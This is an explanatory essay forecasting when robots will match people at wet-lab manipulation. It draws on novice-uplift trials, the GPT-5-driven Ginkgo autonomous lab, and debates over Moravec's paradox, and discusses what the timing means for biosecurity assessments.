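# Forecasting when robots will handle laboratory work as well as people do

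## What is the manipulation gap, and what would count as closing it?

The manipulation gap is the difference between what robots and trained people can physically do with laboratory objects. AI systems can now plan many biology experiments in detail, but a person or machine still has to carry out the steps on real materials. This work mostly happens in wet labs, which are laboratories for handling liquids, cells and other biological or chemical materials, and people still do most of it.

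Pipetting is the most ordinary job in a wet lab. A researcher moves a small, measured volume of liquid from one tube to another with a pipette, a hand-held tool with a plunger and a disposable plastic tip. *Revisiting the Micropipetting Techniques in Biomedical Sciences* (Pushparaj, 2020) describes the technique. The researcher presses the plunger to its first stop, holds the pipette nearly upright, dips the tip just below the surface, lets the plunger rise slowly, and presses it again in the destination tube. The tip can pick up too much liquid if it goes too deep, and it draws in air if it stays too shallow. In a long session, the warmth of the hand also affects the volume, because it expands the air inside the pipette.

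All this takes a trained person perhaps fifteen seconds, according to *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, a 2026 essay based on conversations with people who work in laboratory automation. With very little conscious thought, the researcher finds the rim of a clear tube that holds clear liquid, pushes the tip on hard enough to seal, feels the plunger reach its stop, and starts again after seeing a bubble. Each of these steps is a separate engineering problem for a robot. For example, *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), a project to build a cheap laboratory robot, lists transparent and reflective labware among its main difficulties, because glare and changes in lighting interfere with the software that locates objects in camera images.

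Much of what the researcher does depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to write down. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that a written protocol may include the instruction "pipette gently", but how gently depends on the molecule, the volume, the liquid and the pipette. The effect of training can be measured. In a food-testing study, *Application-Specific Measurement Uncertainty Software for Measuring Enrofloxacin Residue in Aquatic Products*, twenty technicians pipetted 100 microlitres before and after a training course, and the average relative spread of their volumes fell from 4.10% to 1.79%.

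Machines already dispense exact volumes well. *Design and Validation of a Pressure-Driven Liquid Metering System* cites one test in which ten novices often missed the specified tolerances, and another in which a digital pipette on a robot arm kept its errors to about 0.5% or less. Robots struggle with the handling around the measurement, such as when someone has left a tube in a different rack, a cap sticks, or a tip has not seated properly.

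### Three routes from a plan to the bench

An AI system's plan can become a physical experiment through human hands, through fixed automation, or through general-purpose robots.

When a person does lab work by hand, they read the plan and carry it out without anyone having to program anything. They can cope with a missing tube rack or a vague instruction. The result depends on their skill.

Fixed automation is equipment that engineers have set up for one workflow. The standard example is the liquid handler, a machine costing $40,000 to $100,000 that moves liquid between the wells of plastic plates. Someone must first specify every transfer, tune the suction and dispensing speeds to each liquid, and describe the position and dimensions of every container. After that, the machine can repeat the job thousands of times. It can also be faster than people. In *Validated workflows for preparing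 and characterizing core-stained and surface-labeled fluorescent polymer particles*, an automated set-up finished a procedure within 30 minutes, while its pipetting steps took even well-trained people 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

Laboratory robots handle change poorly. Jason Kelly, chief executive of the automation company Ginkgo Bioworks, told Pharmaceutical Technology that a typical workcell, a robot arm surrounded by instruments, "has to run the same experiment it did yesterday". Kelly sells a more flexible alternative, so his remark is partly a sales pitch, but Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026) reach much the same view from a review of published systems in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*. Most of the robots they examined follow scripts in a fixed layout and have little perception or ability to handle errors.

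Cost explains why people still do so much of the work. The essay *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* supposes that an engineer needs forty hours, at $100 an hour, to get a moderately complex protocol running. That $4,000 comes to 40 cents a run over ten thousand identical runs, but $80 a run over fifty, at which point a laboratory might as well have a person do the work. Research protocols change from week to week, so most are run closer to fifty times than ten thousand.

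AI is making fixed automation easier to set up. Anthropic's *model hardware standard research preview* describes a common specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory instruments, and the company reports that it cuts the time needed to connect them from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Some firms also sell access to cloud laboratories, which are automated laboratories where customers order and run experiments remotely. Visitors to Ginkgo's laboratory typed their requests in plain language, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. But Anthropic's specification works only with devices that have a programming interface, so it doesn't cover screw caps or refrigerator doors. Claude, Anthropic's model, also lacked some physical understanding, and researchers at the drug company Genentech had to guide it to recognise that foam in protein samples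 was a physical fault and not a software bug.

General-purpose robots would use the equipment already in the lab. One or two arms, or eventually a humanoid, would pick up the same pipettes, open the same bottles and load the same incubators as the staff. Hatakeyama-Sato, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research*, see this as an alternative to standardising every instrument. They doubt that standardisation can ever cover all experimental work, since new techniques often begin on one-off devices and manufacturers have reasons to keep their own formats.

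The manipulation gap concerns general-purpose robots. Fixed automation already outperforms people in the workflows it was built for, so we learn little about the gap by comparing them there. This complicates forecasting, because laboratories could reorganise their work around machines and let AI systems run a great many experiments while the gap remained large.

### Some robotics vocabulary

A policy is the program or trained model that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Developers often train and test policies in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, where a dropped tube does no damage. Sim-to-real transfer means applying what a policy learned in simulation to a real robot.

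The success rate is the share of attempts at a defined task that meet its success test, so it depends on how strict the test is. *Pipette* (2026), a set of simulated laboratory tasks, includes picking up a test tube. An attempt passes only if the gripper holds the tube securely, lifts it high enough and keeps it steady for a set time, without knocking it over or tilting it too far. The same policy would score higher on a laxer test, such as whether the tube left the bench.

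Transfer means success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A policy's success rate with the brand of bottle and the bench it was trained on doesn't show whether it can handle another brand on another bench.

### Why "closed" needs a definition

Without an agreed definition, one person can announce that the gap has closed when a robot unscrews a cap on video, and another can deny it for as long as some technician somewhere can do something that no robot can. Both could be describing the same machine. Five measures make the disagreement more tractable:

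- success rate on a defined task, next to a trained person's rate on the same task
- transfer to a new laboratory
- length of unattended work, meaning how much the robot gets through before someone has to step in
- speed
- cost, including set-up and supervision as well as the hardware

Robots do not advance on all five together. *WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example. It tested two ways of controlling a robot arm to unscrew the cap of a reagent bottle in two laboratories, Lab X and Lab Y, which differed in their grippers, lighting, bench colour and number of cameras. The first was a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. The team had trained it further on 25 demonstrations from Lab X. The second was a coding agent, a general-purpose language model that received camera images of the scene, wrote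 programs to move the arm, and rewrote them when they failed.

The VLA removed the cap in Lab X but failed in Lab Y, so it passes on success rate in its home lab but not on transfer. The coding agent removed the cap in both labs, but it needed about 49 minutes to get its first grip in Lab Y and 62 minutes in Lab X, for a job that takes a person a few seconds. In Lab Y it closed the gripper on nothing three times before it turned the arm to a better angle. It therefore passes on transfer, at least for this task, but fails badly on speed. The slowness is partly a first-time delay, because once the agent had worked out how to open an incubator door in Lab X, it repeated the job in under three and a half minutes. It never opened the door in Lab Y because it could not reliably line up the arm using the camera, so it stopped before touching anything and returned to its starting position.

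The comparison somewhat favors the coding agent, because it had most of an hour to adjust in Lab Y while the VLA had no local training. Oikawa and colleagues also ran only one adaptation in each laboratory for the cap, so nobody yet knows how often a new attempt would work, and they left whole workflows for later study.

Cheap hardware can come with poor reliability. The robot in *BioProVLA-Agent* costs about $800 to $850, compared with $25,000 to $35,000 for an arm that laboratories commonly use. Its best policy closed a centrifuge lid every time but placed a float in a water bath in only 47% of attempts. On three tasks that needed two arms, such as unscrewing a tube cap, it succeeded in 33% to 55% of attempts. For sequences of several tasks, *BioProVLA-Agent* reports the share of individual steps completed, which was 55% to 75%. That figure is useful to developers, but it is easy to misread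 as the share of sequences the robot finished, which could be much lower.

How long a robot can work unattended needs its own measure for the same reason. When students at Carnegie Mellon University tested a mobile laboratory robot in November 2026, it picked up a plate in 14 of 15 attempts and set it down correctly in 13 of 14, according to the university's *system implementation* page. It completed four of its five full runs on its own. A laboratory that wants to leave a robot working overnight needs to know how often it completes a full run, though five runs are too few to say much about the true rate.

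### Four milestones

Progress on these measures can be marked by four milestones, each of which asks for more than the last.

1. A robot does one bench task dependably in a familiar laboratory. The task might be pouring from a beaker, stirring with a glass rod or pressing the button on a heater, all of which appear in *LabDex* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands in laboratories. "Dependably" means about as often as a trained person succeeds, over enough attempts to tell.
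2. A robot does the same task just as dependably in an unfamiliar laboratory, with no new demonstrations and no engineer on site. It may take some time to adjust, as a new member of staff would.
3. A robot completes a whole protocol without help, using ordinary equipment. It has to notice its own mistakes and either repair them or stop before they ruin the experiment.
4. Robots that meet milestone 3 are available at a price that many laboratories could manage, with set-up and maintenance included.

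Technically, the gap closes at milestone 3, one protocol at a time. A robot that can carry out a simple dilution from start to finish has closed the gap for dilutions, but perhaps for nothing else. The change reaches most laboratories at milestone 4.

Partial progress on a later milestone can come before an earlier one is met. The coding agent in *WetRobo* removed a cap in a second laboratory, a step towards milestone 2, before anyone had shown that it could adapt dependably to even one. Milestone 3 calls for a whole protocol, which needs both dexterity and well-connected equipment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents that act outside the chat window, notes that some laboratories have closely linked instruments but can automate only a narrow range of movements, while others have skilful robots that an AI agent cannot easily control.

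### Why the date matters

Developers and governments use capability assessments, which test or judge whether an AI system could enable serious harm, to decide what safeguards it needs. For biological weapons, these assessments often count the need for skilled hands as a barrier to misuse, because a model may correctly explain a procedure to someone who still cannot perform it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge for an untrained person. "Uplift" is the improvement in people's performance when they have access to an AI system, relative to a comparison group without it. Even with the skill barrier, the margin of safety may be thin. Anthropic strengthened the protections on its most advanced model at the time because it could no longer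 confidently rule out uplift in making biological weapons for people with a basic scientific education.

People disagree about how high the barrier is today. Olvera argues that tacit knowledge still stops people who lack a mentor and years of practice. A reader who has worked with DNA commented on the essay that this is a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination and an understanding of the pipette are enough for the vast majority of solutions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and warn that assessments relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

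If the critics are right, robots matter less to the risk, because a lack of laboratory skill was never much protection. If Olvera is right, the protection is real but temporary. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise transferable in ways it is not today. An assessment that relies on the skill barrier would then depend on when robots can replace that skill. The dates of milestones 3 and 4 matter most, because a robot that only removes caps replaces very little of what a technician can do.

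A company that runs a cloud laboratory can review an order and refuse it. Someone who owns a general-purpose robot in a private lab doesn't need to place an order, so milestone 4 could remove both that check and the need for manual skill.

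## Does physical execution limit AI-driven laboratory work today?

Physical execution does limit AI-driven laboratory work today, but how much depends on the laboratory. In an ordinary wet lab, most beginners still fail at the harder tasks even with advice from AI models, and a lack of manual skill is only part of the reason. In an automated laboratory, robots have already run tens of thousands of experiments designed by an AI model, with dozens of staff supporting the work.

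### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest test of AI advice for laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject.

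After four hours of training in using AI models, the 153 participants were randomly split into two groups. One group of 76 could use ordinary internet resources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Participants had five tasks. The first was to measure small volumes of liquid. The next three were the core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA.

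Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received a goal for each one but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded. The last column is the AI group's rate divided by the other group's, so 1 means no difference.

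| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Growing cells comes closest to significance. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on that task, and its lead was larger among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, at 80% against 63%. This larger difference is significant by the usual test, but Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit from AI and did not adjust for looking at several tasks, so it deserves some caution.

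Other results also suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the final one in assembling DNA, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group got through. These 21 results overlap heavily because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

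So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, such as tripling novices' success on a typical task, but only weak support for the claim that AI made no difference.

### Why AI made so little difference

One possible reason is that the participants' manual skill limited what they could do, since an AI model can explain how to hold a pipette but can't do the physical work for them.

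The results for the simplest task count against this, at least for basic skills. About four in five people in each group learned to measure liquids to within 5%. Few managed it at first, and on the second day the organisers relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks. But half of the internet group had met the full standard after about three days, and half of the AI group after about two. Growing cells also went better than the researchers expected, even without AI, although it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Experts usually think people learn both skills from a mentor.

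Many people failed at assembling DNA because they had to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models often gave them the wrong ones. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no better at requesting the correct ones. Choosing from a list takes no manual skill, so some of the failures on this task began before any physical lab work.

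Still, manual skill probably mattered somewhat. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique better by watching it than by reading about it.

Another possible reason is that the participants used the models badly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. Some barely used the models. In a commentary for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers points out that a trial like this measures both what the model can do and how well people can get it to help them.

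Hong and colleagues found no clear link between success at growing cells and either the amount of AI use or the number of images uploaded. This suggests that poor use doesn't fully explain the results; if it did, heavier users should have done better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

The trial was also too small for success rates this low. The team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had also expected higher success rates and a bigger difference between the groups. Only nine people completed the tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

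Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards how likely the trial was to detect a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success on the core tasks (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled those odds, the chance would have been 73%.

These explanations are compatible, and the trial wasn't designed to separate them. To isolate the effect of manual skill, researchers would need to test another group, such as skilled technicians following the models' plans or novices following an expert's. I think manual skill was one of several limits, as was bad advice on the DNA task.

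The AI's advice has probably improved since the trial. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants got one of them, GPT-5, with only about two weeks left. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. A repeat of the trial today could therefore find a larger benefit from AI even if participants' manual skills were no better.

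### What smaller and online studies add

The pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory is weak evidence of a benefit. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no wet-lab experience had three days to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT running o1, an OpenAI model from before the Active Site trial.

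On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After those who failed tried again, the totals were four and three. Laboratory tests then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. A final difference of one person means very little, especially since staff helped anyone who got stuck.

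The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the study. In an early version, volunteers used ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but volunteers then complained that its long answers slowed the work. Both problems arose when volunteers tried to apply the advice to the equipment, and neither was caused by a lack of manual skill.

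AI helps novices much more on written questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those limited to the internet were right about 5% of the time, and those with AI models more than 17%. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of success.

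The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible. The novices used many of the same models as Active Site's participants, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. So models of the same generation gave a large advantage on written questions but a small, uncertain one in laboratory work.

Manual skill probably doesn't explain this whole difference, because the novices in the study failed to use much of what the models could offer even on tasks with no manual work. Models working alone often beat the novices they were helping. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%.

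AI gave no advantage on only one set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for those tasks, and they suspect this is why the internet group kept up. A missing section of the instructions and some refusals by the models also made that result harder to interpret. Something similar may have happened in the Active Site trial. Standard laboratory techniques are well covered online, so a beginner with YouTube may already have most of the information a model could supply.

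Knowing a field well also doesn't always mean being good at its laboratory work when no human hands are involved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes tests of an AI assistant that runs an atomic-force microscope, which maps surfaces with a very fine probe. Models that answered questions about the field well did not reliably do the work well, even though they controlled the instrument through software.

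Findings from the UK's AI Security Institute are less reassuring. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. The institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks with AI. This is consistent with the Active Site trial, in which some novices did the same. The two would conflict only if far fewer of the institute's novices could have succeeded without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and still counts a lack of experimental skill as a significant barrier for non-experts.

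### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

In the Active Site and Los Alamos studies, beginners received advice from AI. But in work that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026, GPT-5 designed experiments and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston carried them out.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a project to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, so finding a good recipe takes many trials. The team used a protein that glows green so that a machine could easily measure how much each recipe produced.

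In each round, GPT-5 designed 78 recipes per plastic plate, with four copies of each, and a program rejected any design the machines could not run. Ginkgo's software turned the remaining designs into instructions for the equipment. The machines mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm (usually for about 20 hours) and measured how much each mixture glowed. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

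In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The team found serious errors in GPT-5's designs for only two of the 480 plates in the main rounds. In one of these, a unit-conversion mistake left every well with nothing but two sugars.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The team compared its best recipe with a published figure, not with the results of a rival method tried on the same problem with the same machines. Partway through, staff improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the recipe it had to beat. Performance jumped in the next round, and any of these changes could have contributed. When the team tried one of the new recipes on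 twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see with a standard test. All the authors were current or former employees of the two companies.

People also did a good deal of the physical work:

- They made the cell extract and mixed the stock solutions. Eight people worked on the extract alone, and an outside company produced the DNA in bulk.
- They loaded materials and plates onto the machines and took them off again, a job shared by eight people.
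- They wrote every protocol that the machines ran, as well as the software connecting GPT-5 to the laboratory.
- They bought the new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, where these were on sale.
- They watched over the system remotely.
- They tested ingredients by hand when the machines had trouble dispensing them.

They also tested the most promising recipes by hand in small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen than in the plates. The headline figure of $422 comes from such tubes, so it depended partly on manual work.

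In one case, GPT-5 used the data to identify a problem that people then had to fix at the bench. According to its early notes, copies of the same recipe gave very different results, with a relative spread of more than 40% on some plates. Smith and colleagues diluted some ingredients so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical spread fell to 17%.

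### Redesigning the laboratory instead of the robot

Fixed automation already does the repetitive middle steps of an experiment like this one. It measures out liquids, moves plates between instruments, keeps them at the right temperature and reads the results. People still do most of the work at either end, such as preparing materials and loading machines, and they step in when something unexpected happens. They also do the engineering that lets the machines run a new kind of experiment.

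None of Ginkgo's machines needs anything like a human hand. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robot arm that moves plates of one standard shape, and a track carries the plates from cart to cart, so the arm never has to find a clear tube on a cluttered bench. For many of the ingredients, the laboratory replaces the pipette with a dispenser that uses pulses of sound to send droplets from one plate to another, which avoids having to fit a tip or press a plunger. The engineers have removed the difficult movements from the job, which is often easier than building a robot that can perform them.

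Redesign also reduces the manual work each experiment needs. A technician who makes one batch of cell extract may supply thousands of reactions, and one who loads a plate sets up hundreds at once. People are still necessary, but their time no longer limits how many experiments the laboratory can run. Smith and colleagues report that materials, not staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in such a laboratory. OpenAI likewise describes the price of ingredients as the limiting factor once a laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens.

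Automation works best when the experiment fits in standard plates, a machine can measure the result, and the same steps repeat many times with different ingredients. Protein synthesis met all three conditions. Ginkgo's staff could write the protocols once and reuse them for hundreds of plates, which divided the engineering cost across all of them. A cloud laboratory can divide the cost further by selling the same protocol to many customers. That makes automation affordable for a research group that would run the protocol only fifty times and could not justify setting it up alone.

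The same conditions limit what a customer can do. GPT-5 could change the recipe but not the procedure, because the team deliberately restricted it to a fixed set of operations. Anyone who wants a procedure the laboratory doesn't already offer needs its engineers to build one. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* puts it, language models "inherit rather than replace" the engineering requirements of automated laboratories.

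A cloud laboratory can therefore do the physical work for someone without laboratory skills, but only for the procedures it offers, and other people still have to prepare and load the materials. A general-purpose robot would have to take over the jobs that Ginkgo's redesign left to its staff: thawing cell material, mixing stock solutions, filling the machines and working out why an ingredient has turned solid.

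## Does Moravec's paradox predict that the gap will last?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that engineers have found it easier to make a computer play good chess than to make a robot pick up the pieces. It helps explain why the manipulation gap exists, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last. People often cite it as a reason to expect manual skill to stay hard for machines long after they can reason well, though Moravec himself expected machines to close the gap.

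In *Mind Children* (1988), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive the world and move around in it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had made a related point about self-knowledge in *The Society of Mind* (1986): "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote more bluntly in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

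Discussions of the paradox often run three claims together:

- **An observation:** by the 1980s, computers could reason well in narrow fields, while robots could barely handle wooden blocks.
- **An explanation:** evolution has had far longer to refine perception and movement than abstract thought.
- **A prediction:** machines will go on learning intellectual work first and manual work last.

The observation is well supported, but the explanation and the prediction need separate support. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had built two computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but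 the only machines that could move the pieces were complicated and unreliable.

### The evolutionary argument

Moravec's explanation can be set out in four steps:

1. Seeing and moving are hundreds of millions of years old, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
2. The longer evolution has worked on a skill, the better the brain's design for it.
3. The better the brain's design, the harder it is for engineers to match.
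4. Machines will therefore match people's physical skills last.

The ages in step 1 are fairly reliable, but laboratory skills combine old abilities with new ones. Pipetting is new, but people learn it quickly because they inherit good general control of their hands. That is why half the novices in the Active Site trial could measure liquids to the full standard within about three days. A robot has to acquire that general control as well.

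Step 2 needs an extra condition. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He argues that a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, as seeing and moving did.

Erdil also doubts that evolution could have stored finished skills in our genes. He estimates that the connections in a human brain hold about 100 terabytes of information, and the genome only about 400 megabytes. Genes could supply the brain's layout, its way of learning and some instincts, but each person would have to learn the rest. If so, engineers need a way of learning as efficient as the brain's, or enough data to make up for a less efficient one, but they don't have to reproduce what Moravec called "a billion years of experience".

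Step 3 is the weakest because a machine can match a person's performance without copying the design of the brain. Running is an ancient skill, yet in August 2026 two humanoid robots ran 100 metres in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's record. They then crashed into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*.

A skill's evolutionary age also predicts the wrong order of progress. Animals ran long before any had dexterous hands, but robots learned to run before they learned to use their hands. If older skills were always harder for engineers, robots would have learned to use their hands first. Fortune (2025) reports that speakers at its AI conference warned against being dazzled by robots' backflips, because grabbing a glass of water can be harder for a robot.

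Even if all the steps held, the conclusion would give only the order in which machines gain abilities, not the dates. Moravec took his dates from a separate argument about computing power. In 1988 he expected machines to equal people within forty years, including in perceiving and interacting with the world. In 1991 he predicted that robots would be able to manipulate most objects by 2000–2010, which did not happen, and that machines would have most human abilities in the 2030s.

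A shortage of raw computing power no longer explains much of the gap, because the power needed is now largely available. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, estimated that matching a whole brain would take 100 trillion operations a second. Erdil's range for the brain starts at the same figure, and he considers a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, roughly comparable to the brain in computing power.

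### Narayanan's critique

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026), he argues that nobody has tested it. Testing it properly would mean rating how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for machines, then looking for a pattern.

He thinks researchers see a pattern because they ignore two large groups of tasks. Some are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and nobody finds them interesting. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and few researchers work on them because progress is so unlikely. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so the abilities of people and machines look like opposites.

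This argument works well against Pinker's slogan but less well against Moravec's original claim, which compared particular abilities. The example of tic-tac-toe doesn't change the fact that robots in the 1970s needed hours to pick up blocks.

Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics, because it leads people to assume that physical skill is a hard problem and will therefore improve slowly. People once said the same about computer vision, but around 2012 AI systems rapidly became much better at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s but became practical only with graphics chips.

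The best reply is that Moravec himself said machine perception would improve as computers became more powerful, as it did 24 years after his book. The history of machine vision is therefore consistent with the view that perception is hard, but it is strong evidence against concluding that a solution must be far away.

Erdil also uses his version of the paradox to answer the complaint that it has no predictive power. He suggests that people judge a task easy when almost everyone does it about equally well, and that evolution produces this uniformity in the skills it has refined most. Tasks on which the best people far outperform the average should therefore be automated earlier. In December 2024 he named mathematics, software and some forms of art as early candidates, and expected the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to take longer to automate.

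AI has so far advanced in mathematics and software before plumbing, as Moravec's paradox predicts, but this is weak evidence for the paradox's evolutionary explanation. Mathematics and software, unlike plumbing, also have huge amounts of written material to learn from, so anyone who looked only at the available data would have predicted the same order.

Narayanan adds that society usually has time to react, because even breakthrough technologies spread slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Slow adoption is reassuring about jobs but less so about misuse, because someone could do harm with a few capable robots long before most laboratories own one.

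### Too little robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains the gap by a shortage of training data, without appealing to evolution. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) starts from an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. Robots instead need video matched with the commands that moved the robot's motors, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year's worth.

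Most of this data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the same task again and again. Goldberg considers three other sources:

- **Simulation** works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects, because the result depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can mean a dropped glass.
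- **Online video** is plentiful, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube, but software struggles to recover exact finger movements from flat images.
- **Working robots** can record data while they do useful jobs. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting packages.

A large volume of data isn't enough, because Ambi's dataset is more than twenty times the size of the largest teleoperation dataset but comes from a narrow range of work. Goldberg plans to start with such jobs and gradually expand into similar ones.

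His explanation fits the recent record better than one based on evolutionary age. Robots learned to run before they learned to use their hands, as we would expect if simulators are good for training legs but not fingers.

Goldberg's 100,000 years is how long robots would need, at current rates, to collect as much data as a chatbot learns from. It is not a forecast, because the rate is unlikely to stay the same. The total would grow from one year's worth of data to 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years if it doubled every year, or in five if it grew tenfold every year. Nobody has shown that robots need that much data, either. Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will come, and says the question is when.

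He doesn't name a result that would prove him wrong, but his argument implies that a robot would do so if it handled unfamiliar objects and tasks well after training on a tiny fraction of that data. An accurate simulator of touch and friction would instead support his diagnosis, but it would also remove much of the obstacle.

### Missing touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and helped to popularise the paradox in the 1980s, thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises Tesla and the robot maker Figure for planning to teach robots manual skills from video of people at work.

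He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture the right information. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch.

Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. She takes seven seconds in the first video. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long.

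The videos show how much people rely on touch, but they don't show that a machine must. The woman had spent her life learning to use her fingertips and then suddenly lost the feeling in them, whereas a robot could learn from the start to use other signals. When a reader made this objection, Brooks replied that he had nothing against other sensors and was claiming only that ordinary cameras would not be enough.

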